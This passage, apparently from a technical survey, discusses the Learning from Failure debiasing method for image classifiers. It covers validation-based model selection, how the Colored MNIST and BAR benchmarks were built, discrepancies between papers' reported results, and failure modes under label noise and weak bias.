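The simplest candidate is worst-class accuracy, the accuracy on whichever class the model classifies worst. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared stopping rules with an oracle that picks the point of highest worst-group accuracy. Averaged over six datasets, worst-group accuracy was 1.8 points below the oracle's when stopping at the highest worst-class accuracy, and 15.0 points below when stopping at the highest overall accuracy. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) also uses worst-class accuracy when group labels are missing.

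Much of this advantage seems to come from unequal class sizes. In CelebA, other hair colours outnumber blond by 5.7 to 1, so a model can classify blond people poorly, including blond men, and still have high overall accuracy, but its worst-class accuracy will be low. On MetaShift, a dataset of cats and dogs without this imbalance, the two rules lost almost the same amount, 1.5 and 1.9 points. Worst-class accuracy would fail on Colored MNIST because each digit has about the same share of conflicting images. A model that relies only on colour therefore scores about 99% in every class and again beats the fair model.

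LfF did badly in Yang and colleagues' benchmark when they selected its settings by worst-class accuracy. Its worst-group accuracy averaged 52.9% over 12 datasets, compared with 59.9% for ordinary training, though several of these datasets have no strong shortcut to correct. On CelebA it reached 53.0%, while Tsirigotis and colleagues list 77.2% for LfF with settings selected using bias labels. On Waterbirds, the figures are 75.0% and 75.2%. The experiments differ in other ways, so the 24-point gap on CelebA only roughly indicates how much the labels help.

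Waterbirds may show no gap because its official validation set is balanced across groups. As Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues point out, this means that even ordinary accuracy on the set contains information about the bias. They reweighted the images to remove this advantage. The same caution applies to *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026), which reports 89.3% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds without group labels and 90.9% with them. The paper limits this finding to validation data that resemble the test data. Users with only biased data cannot meet this condition.

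Tsirigotis and colleagues propose using a biased network to stand in for the missing labels. They sort the validation images by true label y and by the class b that the biased network predicts, then average the accuracy over all K² combinations, where K is the number of classes:

score = (1/K²) Σ_(y,b) accuracy on images with label y and biased prediction b.

If the biased network relies only on colour, b identifies the colour. A model that also relies only on colour is then right in 10 of the 100 combinations, so it scores 10%, while the fair model scores 85%. But if the biased network classifies every image correctly, b always equals y, and the score becomes an average over classes on the biased data.

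To prevent this, they train only a linear classifier on frozen self-supervised features, because such a classifier cannot easily fit every image. On Corrupted CIFAR-10 at a 1% share, the correlation between this score and unbiased test accuracy was 0.82 (confidence interval 0.72–0.89). It was 0.69 (0.59–0.77) when the biased network was an ordinary supervised one, so the intervals overlap slightly.

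The score is harder to use in practice because many combinations contain hardly any images. A validation set of 5,000 images with a 1% conflicting share has 50 conflicting images for 90 combinations of digit and unusual colour. Tsirigotis and colleagues use the minimum over combinations instead of the average when there are few classes. The score also depends on the same assumption as LfF. If the biased network has learned something other than the shortcut, both training and selection go wrong, and the problem cannot be detected from the score.

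Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues instead remove the method-specific settings with a method called TAB. It trains an ordinary network and records each image's loss throughout training. It then divides each class into two clusters by these loss histories, repeats images from the smaller cluster until the two are equal in size, and trains a new network on the result. TAB did better than LfF with a selected q on four of the five datasets in the table above and matched it on CelebA. On Waterbirds and CelebA, though, TAB reached 55.92% and 40.00%, well below the roughly 67% that LfF could reach with the best q.

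### A workable procedure

1. **Fix the settings in advance.** Use q = 0.7 and a decay of 0.7, set the training length, and take the learning rate from ordinary training. The evidence for this q is indirect. The best value on the test set was at least 0.5 on four of Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues' five biased datasets, but Shrestha and colleagues' result on CelebA points the other way. Nam and colleagues report no other value for the decay, so that default is only a convention.

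2. **Do not select or stop by overall validation accuracy.** This advice has the best support, from the experiments of both Yang and Espinosa Zarlenga and their colleagues. If the classes differ greatly in size, worst-class accuracy is a reasonable substitute.

3. **Log the scores W and the accuracy of both networks.** In Lee and colleagues' experiments, a wider gap between the average W of aligned and conflicting samples went with a more accurate f_D, but measuring that gap takes bias labels. Without them, one can only check whether a small group of samples has much higher scores than the rest, and using this as a check is an inference from their results. If nearly all scores stay around 0.5, the weighting is doing almost nothing. Maximising the disagreement between the networks would be a mistake, because an f_D that has learned nothing also disagrees with f_B.

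4. **Collect a small bias-labelled validation set if possible.** The hundred aligned and hundred conflicting images suggested earlier for plotting loss curves can serve here too, provided they stay out of training. If f_D classifies 75% of a hundred conflicting images correctly, the standard error is about 4.3 points, enough to detect a bad setting but not to rank similar ones. Delzer and Bender warn that a long search with only two minority images in the validation set can select a model that got both right by chance. A model that is right half the time does so in a quarter of cases, so among 20 independent models of this kind, at least one almost certainly will.

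5. **Compare only a few settings, and keep a second labelled set for the final measurement.** The winner's accuracy on the images used to choose it is too high on average, and more so the more settings one tries. This follows from basic statistics and applies even when the bias labels are perfect.

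## Results on Colored MNIST, BAR and other image benchmarks

Nam and colleagues built two of the datasets that later papers use to compare their methods. In Colored MNIST, they set the strength of the shortcut. BAR contains photographs in which the shortcut arises naturally, and it has no bias labels.

### How Colored MNIST is built

Nam and colleagues drew ten RGB values at random and used them in all their experiments. Each value is the centre of a normal distribution with the same small spread in red, green and blue. They paired each digit with one of these distributions. An aligned image takes its colour from its digit's distribution, and a conflicting image takes it from one of the other nine. If a share c of the images conflict, a digit's colour therefore comes from its own distribution with probability 1 − c and from each of the others with probability c/9.

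Images that conflict with the usual pairing of digit and colour make up 0.5%, 1%, 2% or 5% of the training set. At 0.5%, that is 300 of the 60,000 training images, or three to four for each of the 90 unusual pairs. The test set has 10,000 images.

The DisEnt paper uses a slightly different version. Lee and colleagues list 55,000 training images, of which 249, 491, 986 or 2,449 are conflicting at the same four nominal shares. These counts are about nine tenths of what the percentages imply. A likely reason is that they drew the conflicting colours from all ten, so one in ten matched the digit by chance. A nominal 1% therefore means about 600 conflicting images in one paper and 491 in the other.

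### How BAR was built

Biased Action Recognition (BAR) pairs six actions with typical places: climbing with a rock wall, diving with an underwater scene, fishing with a water surface, racing with a paved track, throwing with a playing field, and vaulting with the sky. Nam and colleagues took photographs from two existing action datasets and Google Image Search, and removed illustrations and images with plain backgrounds.

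Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, then answered yes-or-no questions about whether each photograph clearly showed the action and whether it contained the typical place, and drew a box around the place. Images of an action in its typical place went into the training set, and the other valid images went into the evaluation set. This gave 1,941 training and 654 evaluation images, unevenly spread over the classes. Diving has 520 training and 159 evaluation images, while fishing has only 163 and 42.

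Nam and colleagues use the 654 photographs in the BAR evaluation set as bias-conflicting test images. They assume only that most photographs outside the typical pairs of action and place conflict with the bias, so some of the 654 may not.

### LfF's original results

The table gives the main results from 2020, averaged over three runs. The figures are unbiased accuracies, except for BAR, where they are accuracies on the evaluation set. Group DRO, unlike LfF, uses bias labels during training.

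| Dataset | Conflicting share | Ordinary training | LfF | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 5% | 77.63% | 85.39% | 84.50% |
| Colored MNIST | 1% | 50.34% | 74.01% | 71.33% |
| Colored MNIST | 0.5% | 35.34% | 63.39% | 59.67% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, first version | 1% | 22.72% | 41.37% | 32.11% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, first version | 0.5% | 17.93% | 31.66% | 29.26% |
| CelebA, hair colour | as collected | 70.25% | 84.24% | 85.43% |
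| CelebA, heavy makeup | as collected | 62.00% | 66.20% | 64.88% |
| BAR | none intended | 51.85% | 62.98% | – |

LfF improves on ordinary training in every row. When 1% of the training examples conflict with the bias, it recovers about half of the accuracy lost to the shortcut on Colored MNIST (24 of 46 points) and a third on Corrupted CIFAR-10 (19 of 57).

LfF also beats Group DRO in every row except CelebA hair colour, which is surprising for a method that never sees the bias labels. For heavy makeup, Nam and colleagues note that Group DRO aims to improve the worst group rather than the average. This fits their figures for conflicting images, where Group DRO scores 50.24% and LfF 45.48%. But on Colored MNIST at a 1% share, LfF is also better on conflicting images, with 74.19% against 69.58%.

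Group DRO may also have done worse than LfF because it was poorly suited to these runs. Colored MNIST has 100 groups, and when only 1% of the training images conflict with the bias, 90 of those groups contain about seven images each. Nam and colleagues also don't mention using strong regularisation or early stopping, which Group DRO needs with large networks. LfF's lead is therefore weak evidence that bias labels add little.

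### Where the gain on BAR comes from

LfF gained 11 points on BAR, although the training set was meant to contain only typical pairs, in which case LfF should have had nothing to learn from. Kim and colleagues, who introduced LWBC, also describe the original training set as containing only aligned images.

Sorting mistakes could have left some conflicting images in the training set. If the workers misplaced 1% of the training images, the set would contain 19 conflicting images, more than the 14 in the version of BAR used for BiasEnsemble.

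Another possibility is that the typical place is more prominent in some aligned images than in others. In an example from Kim and colleagues, most training images in the diving class show scuba divers, or people falling into water against a blue background, while the evaluation images show people jumping from a platform or springboard. LWBC gave low weights to the scuba images and higher weights to images of platform jumps. LfF may do something similar, though this example comes from a version of BAR with 1% conflicting images.

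An experiment by Seo and colleagues supports this explanation. They trained LfF on four datasets without any conflicting images and chose the final model by its accuracy on biased validation data.

| Dataset | Conflicting accuracy, ordinary training | Conflicting accuracy, LfF | Aligned accuracy, ordinary training | Aligned accuracy, LfF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 0.56% | 1.13% | 99.96% | 99.98% |
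| BFFHQ | 37.96% | 39.52% | 99.32% | 97.88% |
| Dogs & Cats | 20.03% | 30.35% | 97.32% | 83.45% |
| Waterbirds | 21.74% | 39.91% | 95.09% | 83.47% |

LfF gave no improvement on Colored MNIST, where every aligned digit shows its colour equally clearly. On Waterbirds and Dogs & Cats, it raised accuracy on conflicting images by 18 and 10 points but lowered accuracy on aligned images by 12 and 14. BAR's evaluation set excludes typical pairs, so it would capture the gain on conflicting images but not the loss on aligned ones.

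Chance may also have contributed. Over the three runs, accuracy on BAR had a standard deviation of 5.92 points with ordinary training and 2.76 with LfF. The gap between their mean accuracies is about three times its standard error, which with so few runs falls just short of significance at the usual 5% level. Accuracy varied most on the climbing class, where ordinary training scored 59.05% with a standard deviation of 17.48 points and LfF scored 79.36%.

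### The same method in different papers

Later papers ran LfF again, with very different results. All the Colored MNIST figures below are for a nominal conflicting share of 1%.

| Paper | Dataset | Ordinary training | LfF | DisEnt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nam and colleagues | Colored MNIST | 50.34% | 74.01% | – |
| Lee and colleagues, DisEnt | Colored MNIST | 52.09% | 61.89% | 81.73% |
| Lee and colleagues, BiasEnsemble | Colored MNIST | 51.14% | 76.81% | 79.99% |
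| Nam and colleagues | BAR, original split | 51.85% | 62.98% | – |
| Kim and colleagues | BAR, 1% conflicting | 35.32% | 48.15% | 52.31% |
| Lee and colleagues, BiasEnsemble | BAR, 1% conflicting | 70.55% | 70.16% | 70.33% |

On Colored MNIST, the three papers' accuracies for ordinary training are within two points of each other, so their versions of the dataset are about equally hard. Their accuracies for LfF differ by 15 points. Sampling error is under half a point with 10,000 test images, so the likely cause is how each team trained LfF and chose its models. The DisEnt paper gives a learning rate of 0.01 for Colored MNIST, ten times the rate Nam and colleagues used. If LfF was trained at that rate too, this may explain its low score. The BiasEnsemble figures are the best test accuracies reached during each run, which favours a method whose accuracy fluctuates.

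The disagreement affects how large DisEnt's improvement over LfF seems. DisEnt leads by 20 points in its own paper but by only three in the BiasEnsemble paper, which shares three authors with it. Whether LfF helps or hurts can also depend on the paper. At a 5% share, LfF reached 85.39% against 77.63% for ordinary training in Nam and colleagues' experiments, but 80.57% against 82.17% in the DisEnt paper.

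Even for ordinary training, reported accuracy on BAR ranges from 35% to 71%, partly because the data differ. Kim and colleagues held out a tenth of the original training set for validation and set the share of conflicting images to 1%. The BiasEnsemble experiments also include conflicting images. Starting weights probably matter more. Nam and colleagues and the BiasEnsemble team both started from a pretrained ResNet-18. Kim and colleagues do not specify the starting weights of their ordinary network, but its 35.32% accuracy suggests that it was trained only on BAR's few images, without pretraining.

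Pretraining cannot explain the difference between 51.85% and 70.55%, since both networks had it. The BiasEnsemble networks trained for about twenty times as many passes, had a few conflicting images to learn from, and were selected on the test set, which benefits their scores. Seo and colleagues measured how much such selection can affect results on Dogs & Cats without conflicting training images. Choosing the model by conflicting test accuracy instead of biased validation accuracy raised the conflicting accuracy of LfF with BiasEnsemble from 40.12% to 74.91%, but lowered its aligned accuracy from 71.62% to 39.00%, so the average hardly changed. BAR's evaluation set would again capture only the gain in conflicting accuracy.

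*Sebra* (2025) reports 68.00% for ordinary training on BAR and 68.30% for LfF, close to the BiasEnsemble figures. In both papers, ordinary training beats the 62.98% originally reported for LfF. LfF gained 11 to 13 points over weak baselines but almost nothing over strong ones, so the BAR results provide little evidence that LfF improves on a well-trained ordinary network.

The small evaluation set adds uncertainty. At an accuracy of 60%, the standard error on 654 images is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 654), or about 1.9 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of nearly four points on either side. If accuracy is averaged equally over the six classes, the standard error is 2.1 points, because the fishing class has so few images. Averaging over more training runs does not reduce this error, since every run uses the same test images. Comparisons between two methods on the same images can be more precise,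 because both methods tend to fail on the same hard images.

### BiasEnsemble and DisEnt under one protocol

The BiasEnsemble paper by Lee and colleagues has the broadest comparison of these methods under common settings. In the table, "BE" means that BiasEnsemble filtered the biased network's training set.

| Dataset | Conflicting share | Ordinary | LfF | LfF + BE | DisEnt | DisEnt + BE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
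| Colored MNIST | 0.5% | 34.75% | 63.55% | 69.70% | 68.49% | 71.34% |
| Colored MNIST | 1% | 51.14% | 76.81% | 81.17% | 79.99% | 82.11% |
| Colored MNIST | 5% | 82.82% | 89.65% | 90.04% | 89.91% | 90.15% |
| BFFHQ | 0.5% | 55.64% | 65.19% | 67.36% | 62.08% | 67.56% |
| BFFHQ | 1% | 60.96% | 69.24% | 75.08% | 66.00% | 73.48% |
| BFFHQ | 5% | 82.88% | 79.80% | 85.48% | 80.68% | 84.84% |
| Dogs & Cats | 1% | 48.06% | 71.72% | 81.52% | 65.74% | 80.74% |
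| BAR | 1% | 70.55% | 70.16% | 73.36% | 70.33% | 73.29% |
| BAR | 5% | 82.53% | 82.95% | 83.87% | 83.13% | 84.96% |

BiasEnsemble helps in every row, most on Dogs & Cats. It adds little on Colored MNIST at a 5% share, where LfF already does well. On BFFHQ at the same share, plain LfF and DisEnt both do worse than ordinary training, but with BiasEnsemble both do slightly better than it.

DisEnt beats LfF on Colored MNIST at these shares but trails it on Dogs & Cats and at the two lower shares of BFFHQ. Swapping features seems to work best when the two attributes are as easy to separate as shape and colour.

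ReBias, which requires knowing that the shortcut is local, scored 82.78% on Colored MNIST at a 1% share and 96.45% at 5%, higher than any other method in the table. It also used a convolutional network, while the others used a plain three-layer one. On BAR at a 1% share, ReBias scored 73.04%, about the same as LfF with BiasEnsemble.

### How much of LWBC's result comes from its features

LWBC combines its committee with self-supervised features. Kim and colleagues also trained an ordinary classifier on the same features, which shows how much each part contributes. They tested models trained on ImageNet-9 using ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that a standard ImageNet network misclassifies.

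| Test | Ordinary training | LfF | Self-supervised features, ordinary training | LWBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAR, 1% conflicting | 35.32% | 48.15% | 60.88% | 62.03% |
| NICO | 42.61% | 40.18% | 52.24% | 52.84% |
| ImageNet-A | 24.9% | 24.6% | 34.21% | 35.97% |
| CelebA hair colour, unbiased | 70.25% | 84.24% | 80.48% | 88.90% |

On BAR, the features account for 25.6 of the 26.7 points that LWBC gains over ordinary training. The committee adds only 1.15 points, or seven or eight images if the test set still has 654. That contribution could be zero, because the standard error of the difference is about 1.2 points even if the classifiers with and without the committee disagree on which answers they get right for only a tenth of those images. The features also account for most of the gain on NICO and ImageNet-A.

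The exception is CelebA, where the features account for 10 points and the committee for another 8. The committee matters even more for worst-group accuracy, where LWBC reaches 85.5% and LfF, on a larger network, reaches 70.6%.

The term "self-supervised" is also a little misleading for BAR and NICO. Both datasets are small, so Kim and colleagues started the self-supervised training from ImageNet weights. The 25.6 points may come as much from ImageNet as from self-supervision, and the experiment lacks the obvious control, an ordinary classifier on the ImageNet features. In two other papers, pretrained networks with ordinary training scored 68% to 71% on BAR, above LWBC, but the protocols differ, so the scores aren't directly comparable.

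### Corrupted CIFAR-10 and BFFHQ

Scores on Corrupted CIFAR-10 depend on which corruptions the dataset contains. For the DisEnt paper, Lee and colleagues chose their own ten and applied them at the highest severity. With 1% bias-conflicting samples, LfF scored 33.07% on this version and DisEnt scored 36.49%. On the two original versions, LfF scored 41.54% and 42.32% in their runs, close to the 41.37% and 41.29% that Nam and colleagues reported, while DisEnt scored 44.43% and 43.64%. LfF's results on this dataset are therefore reproducible, and its score is eight or nine points lower on Lee and colleagues' version because the corruptions differ.

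BFFHQ counts people aged 10 to 29 as young and those aged 40 to 59 as old. With 0.5% conflicting images in the training set, the DisEnt paper reported 63.87% accuracy for DisEnt and 62.2% for LfF, while the BiasEnsemble paper reported 62.08% for DisEnt and 65.19% for LfF. Half of the 1,000 test images are conflicting, and accuracy on those 500 has a standard error of about 2.1 points, so neither difference is large enough to show which method is better. According to Ciranni and colleagues, the official validation set contains only aligned images.

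### Scores from 2025 and 2026

The methods with the highest recent scores use different kinds of help. The table lists each method with the ordinary baseline from the same paper.

| Method | Dataset | Ordinary training | Score | Help and selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Sebra* | BAR | 68.00% | 75.36% | assumes a small supervised validation set |
| Ciranni and colleagues, LfF version | BAR, original split | 51.85% | 72.81% | synthetic images, no validation set |
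| Ciranni and colleagues, Group DRO version | BFFHQ, 0.5%, conflicting accuracy | 60.13% | 74.67% | synthetic images, no validation set |
| *Bias In, Bias Out?* | Corrupted CIFAR-10, 1% | 26.89% | 42.44% | bias labels in training, pretrained network |
| Seo and colleagues | Colored MNIST, 0%, conflicting accuracy | 0.56% | 91.28% | pretrained editing models, biased validation set |

*Sebra* ranks the training images by how strongly they seem to carry the shortcut. An image leaves training once the network gives its correct class a probability p above a threshold, and the images that leave earliest rank as the most biased. The remaining images are weighted by p^(1/β), where β is a hyperparameter. This weight has the same form as the factor p^q in the gradient of GCE. A contrastive loss then trains the final classifier to give an image features similar to those of less biased images in its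 class and different from those of equally biased ones. The 7.4-point gain on BAR is more convincing than most because the baseline is strong.

Ciranni and colleagues report a larger gain on BAR, 21 points, but they reuse the 2020 figures for ordinary training and LfF. Against a baseline of 68%, the gain would be about five points. Their comparison also includes LWBC's 62.03%, which comes from Kim and colleagues' modified split.

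On Corrupted CIFAR-10, *Bias In, Bias Out?* compares its 42.44% with 33.07% for LfF and 36.49% for DisEnt, both taken from the DisEnt paper. Neither method used bias labels. The 42.44% includes finetuning after the subnetwork was extracted. Without finetuning, the subnetwork scored 23.14%, below ordinary training, with a spread of 11.42 points between runs.

The 91.28% result on Colored MNIST depends on pretrained image editors. Among methods that learn only from the biased images, DeNetDM and BiaSwap reached about 85% and 86% when 1% of the training images were bias-conflicting, about ten points below a network trained on data without the shortcut.

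## How the method fails and how to recognise it

Several of LfF's failures follow from how it weights training samples. It lowers a sample's weight whenever f_B classifies the sample well, for whatever reason, and cannot raise the weight again if f_D starts to get the sample wrong. The weighted loss of a sample is L_B·L_D/(L_B + L_D), which never exceeds L_B. If f_B's loss on an image is 0.001, that image adds less than 0.001 to the loss that f_D minimises, however badly f_D classifies it.

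### Lost accuracy on the majority

Luo and colleagues measured this cost on chest X-rays when they tested Ada-ABC, their council of biased classifiers. The task was to detect pneumonia, and the shortcut was the collection an image came from. The table gives areas under the ROC curve. Only Group DRO uses bias labels. The last column comes from their earlier paper, in which they tested most of the same methods on 800 images from a third source, PadChest.

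| Conflicting share | Method | Aligned | Conflicting | Average of the two | PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Ordinary training | 0.990 | 0.049 | 0.520 | 0.608 |
| 1% | LfF | 0.775 | 0.644 | 0.709 | 0.739 |
| 1% | DisEnt | 0.693 | 0.755 | 0.724 | 0.617 |
| 1% | Ada-ABC | 0.751 | 0.812 | 0.782 | – |
| 1% | Group DRO | 0.743 | 0.852 | 0.797 | 0.899 |
| 5% | Ordinary training | 0.979 | 0.205 | 0.592 | 0.686 |
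| 5% | LfF | 0.696 | 0.864 | 0.780 | 0.886 |
| 5% | DisEnt | 0.690 | 0.849 | 0.770 | 0.764 |
| 5% | Ada-ABC | 0.847 | 0.736 | 0.792 | – |
| 5% | Group DRO | 0.687 | 0.899 | 0.793 | 0.902 |

At a 5% share, LfF loses 0.283 on aligned images and gains 0.659 on conflicting ones. It also does much better on PadChest, so it is worth using if the network will be applied elsewhere. A hospital whose new patients resemble the training data would mostly see the drop on aligned images.

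Much of that loss is unavoidable. Ordinary training reached 0.979 by recognising the source, and Group DRO, which has the true bias labels, falls just as far. But LfF also does worse on aligned images than on conflicting ones, and a network that ignored the source would have no obvious reason to do so. The conflicting images may be easier, since Group DRO shows the same gap. Alternatively, LfF may give them too much weight. In the third stage of the earlier worked example, aligned samples had a score of 0.01 and conflicting ones 0.96. These scores give the two groups about equal total weight when 1% of samples are conflicting, but at 5% the conflicting group gets 84%. In a two-class task, f_D can then lower its loss by learning the shortcut in reverse.

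One can check during training, without bias labels, whether the weighting favours conflicting samples too heavily. If f_B has learned the shortcut, the samples it misclassifies are roughly the conflicting ones. In data without the shortcut, conflicting samples would make up (K − 1)/K of the total for K classes, or half when there are two. If the misclassified samples hold far more than that share of the total weight, the weighting has probably gone too far. With a small set of bias-labelled samples, one can instead check whether accuracy is much higher on conflicting samples than on aligned ones, which is a sign of the same problem.

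Ada-ABC is meant to prevent this by also training f_D to agree with the council where the council is right. At a 5% share it keeps more of the aligned performance, but its average is only 0.012 above LfF's. Its advantage is larger at 1%, where LfF was unstable. Across three runs, LfF's results had a standard deviation of 0.111 on aligned images and 0.088 on conflicting ones, but only 0.013 on their average, so the runs differed mainly in the balance between the two groups.

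LfF's aligned accuracy of about 60% on Corrupted CIFAR-10, which a reviewer of Nam and colleagues' paper questioned, reflects a loss of the same kind. It is uncertain how much of this loss LfF could have avoided, because ordinary training on unbiased data reached 80% in Nam and colleagues' experiments but only 67.91% in Kuang and colleagues', which is not far above 60%.

LfF did worse overall than ordinary training on two of Luo and colleagues' other datasets. One is the chest-drain dataset, in which most training images of pneumothorax contain a drain and no healthy image does. LfF lowered the area under the curve from 0.875 to 0.868 for cases with a drain and from 0.753 to 0.728 for cases without one. The second drop is barely larger than the spread between runs, so this is stronger evidence that LfF failed to help than that it did harm.

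In the other dataset, the network uses abdominal scans to predict heart disease within a year, and age is the bias attribute. LfF raised the area on conflicting patients from 0.345 to 0.621, but the overall area fell from 0.724 to 0.618. Only 228 of the 5,227 training patients became ill, so f_B probably has a high loss on many of them simply because they are rare. Age is also a real risk factor for heart disease, and a network that ignores it loses useful information, so the choice of bias attribute may explain the drop as much as LfF does.

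### Mislabelled samples

A red 0 mislabelled as a 5 gives f_B a high loss, just as a conflicting image does, because f_B predicts 0 from the colour. Suppose that 600 of 60,000 training images are conflicting and another 600 are aligned but mislabelled. The table uses the losses from the same stage of the worked example, when f_D has nearly learned the digits. If f_D gives the true digit a probability of 0.9, it gives a wrong label about 0.01, so its loss on a mislabelled image is about 4.5. The last two columns show how strongly the images push up the score of their labelled class.

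| Training images | Number | f_B, f_D losses | W | Push per image, W(1 − p_y) | Total push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned, correct label | 58,800 | 0.001, 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0009 | 55 |
| Conflicting, correct label | 600 | 8, 0.3 | 0.96 | 0.25 | 150 |
| Aligned, wrong label | 600 | 8, 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 380 |

The mislabelled images make up 1% of the data but contribute 65% of the weighted gradient. Because f_D also fails to predict their labels, they have lower scores than the conflicting images but large gradients.

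Without any conflicting images, f_D's loss on correctly labelled images can keep rising if f_D cannot distinguish them from the mislabelled ones. For example, when this loss is 0.1, the current weights make a loss of about 0.5 optimal. At 0.5, the correctly labelled images have lost so much weight that the optimum moves to about 1.5. At 1.5, it moves to 2.5, where f_D gives the true digit a lower probability than a random guess would.

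Duboudin, Dellandréa and colleagues observed such a collapse in *Look Beyond Bias with Entropic Adversarial Data Augmentation* (2023). They gave every digit its usual colour and replaced 1% of the labels with random ones. The test images had the same colours and the same noise, so there was no shortcut to unlearn and a method only had to avoid lowering accuracy. Ordinary training scored 99.2%, DisEnt 99.1% and JTT 99.3%. LfF reached 63.9% at the start of training, then collapsed and never recovered. The paper does not explain why DisEnt, which uses the same score, did not collapse too. The 1% noise rate is mild compared with the estimate of 3.3% that the paper cites for common image datasets.

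*Denoising after Entropy-based Debiasing* (Ahn and Yun, 2022) tested the harder case in which the data contain both conflicting and mislabelled samples. "Noise" is the percentage of labels replaced at random, and the last column gives results for DENEB, the method the paper proposes.

| Dataset | Noise | Ordinary training | LfF | DisEnt | DENEB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, 1% conflicting | 10% | 39.24% | 29.87% | 31.49% | 91.81% |
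| Colored MNIST, 5% conflicting | 50% | 70.13% | 57.97% | 69.20% | 94.55% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, 1% conflicting | 10% | 25.43% | 24.51% | 22.52% | 26.05% |
| BAR | 10% | 54.37% | 53.62% | 55.80% | 62.30% |
| BFFHQ | 10% | 71.38% | 54.35% | 67.44% | 75.24% |

LfF is below ordinary training in every row, and DisEnt in all but one. On Colored MNIST, Ahn and Yun also plotted the scores at the end of training and found that those of mislabelled aligned samples and correctly labelled conflicting ones overlapped. (They describe gender as the target in BFFHQ and age as the bias, the reverse of other papers, so their BFFHQ figures do not compare directly with earlier ones.)

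Cleaning the labels first does not solve the problem. Ahn and Yun ran several standard denoising methods on biased data. Nearly all of them removed almost every mislabelled sample, but they also removed most of the conflicting samples, because those are hard to learn too. When the conflicting samples had 50 times their usual weight, the methods kept them and still removed the mislabelled ones. Denoising should therefore come after debiasing, but the debiasing step must not rely on the labels.

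DENEB first trains a biased network mostly on samples with a low loss, which are aligned and correctly labelled. It then computes the entropy of this network's prediction for each image, a measure of uncertainty that does not depend on the label, and draws uncertain images more often. A red 0 labelled 5, for example, is rarely drawn because the network's prediction for it is confident. Finally, DENEB trains the main network on the drawn images with GCE, used here for its original purpose of resisting wrong labels.

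This requires a different kind of biased network from LfF's. A network that used only colour would be just as confident about a green 0 as about a red one, so the entropy would not separate them. The biased network has to use both colour and shape, so that its predictions are less certain when the two point to different classes. That may be why DENEB gains a lot on Colored MNIST but little on Corrupted CIFAR-10, where the objects are much harder to learn.

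*A Simple Remedy for Dataset Bias via Self-Influence* (2024) adapts influence functions, a standard tool for finding wrong labels, to find conflicting samples. It uses them to build a small set with a high proportion of conflicting samples. This set can also be used to correct a model that another method has already debiased. According to the paper, mistaking aligned samples for conflicting ones can strengthen the bias.

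The simplest check is to look at the hundred images with the highest scores W. If many are mislabelled, their labels should be corrected, or the images removed, before retraining. Where wrong labels are hard to see, as in X-rays, an expert needs to do the check. A sudden fall in f_D's accuracy soon after training begins is another warning sign.

### Weak bias, or none

Vandenhirtz and colleagues trained LfF on data with conflicting shares of up to 20%. The table gives unbiased accuracy.

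| Conflicting share | Colored MNIST, ordinary | Colored MNIST, LfF | Corrupted CIFAR-10, ordinary | Corrupted CIFAR-10, LfF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 43.70% | 60.42% | 22.26% | 30.04% |
| 1% | 59.41% | 68.91% | 28.22% | 39.39% |
| 2% | 73.28% | 76.97% | 34.90% | 47.26% |
| 5% | 85.48% | 81.18% | 46.89% | 55.77% |
| 10% | 91.24% | 81.99% | 57.11% | 59.29% |
| 20% | 94.92% | 70.18% | 67.57% | 64.50% |

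LfF stops helping when the share of images that conflict with the bias reaches between 2% and 5% on Colored MNIST, and between 10% and 20% on Corrupted CIFAR-10, so the limit depends on the dataset. On Colored MNIST, LfF also did worse at 20% than at 5%, even though the data contained four times as many conflicting images.

Kuang and colleagues distinguished two ways a bias can be weak. Magnitude is how much a particular value, such as red, changes the class probabilities. Prevalence is the share of samples that have any such value. The standard benchmarks are high in both. Kuang and colleagues built versions of Colored MNIST that are not high in both, and measured accuracy on a balanced test set. The last column gives the accuracy with their remedy, DiD, added.

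| Link between colour and digit | Ordinary training | LfF | LfF with DiD |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten colours match their digit in 98% of cases | 53.4% | 64.6% | 68.0% |
| One colour matches in 98% of cases, the rest are neutral | 89.8% | 63.3% | 89.1% |
| All ten colours match in 50% of cases | 91.7% | 69.7% | 91.1% |
| No link | 94.1% | 70.2% | 93.2% |

Another reviewer of Nam and colleagues' paper had asked how LfF would perform on an unbiased training set. In the last row, which covers this case, LfF loses 24 points. It loses 16 points on Corrupted CIFAR-10 without a bias.

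LfF does damage by giving little weight to the neutral samples, which are the best ones for learning the digit. Their weight is low because f_B learns the target from them. Kuang and colleagues confirmed the low weights by tracking them in the version with one biased colour. In the unbiased data, f_D presumably trains mostly on digits that are hard for f_B to classify, such as badly written ones. LfF also fails on conflicting images. With one biased colour, it classified 58.0% of them correctly, compared with 85.2% for ordinary training.

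DiD ("Debias in Destruction") keeps f_B from learning the target by cutting each of its training images into patches and shuffling the patches, which destroys the shape of the digit but leaves the colour. On the weakly biased and unbiased versions of Colored MNIST, this removes nearly all the harm LfF does but gives no gain over ordinary training. On unbiased Corrupted CIFAR-10, LfF with DiD remains ten points below ordinary training.

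DiD also requires some of the knowledge that LfF was designed not to need, because the user must know how to destroy the target while preserving the shortcut. Shuffling patches works when the target is a shape and the shortcut is a colour or texture. Its effect is less clear for faces when the target is age and the shortcut is gender, because both depend partly on the same features.

The most reliable sign of this failure is that an ordinary network outperforms f_D on conflicting images. Checking for this requires one extra training run and a few dozen labelled images. The test of f_B on held-out conflicting images, described earlier, can provide a second sign.

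Duboudin and colleagues also tested the opposite extreme, a shortcut without exceptions, by adding a small patch to photographs from CIFAR-10. In one version the patch's colour always matched the class, and in another its position did. On test images that all had the same patch, LfF and ordinary training both scored between 10.0% and 10.6%, where chance is 10%. Both scored 100% on validation images with the shortcut, so a user who had only such images would not notice the failure. The method proposed by Duboudin and colleagues, which generates images that confuse the classifier but preserve everything the classifier has not yet used, scored 78.9% and 75.6% on the two versions of the test.

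### Several shortcuts at once

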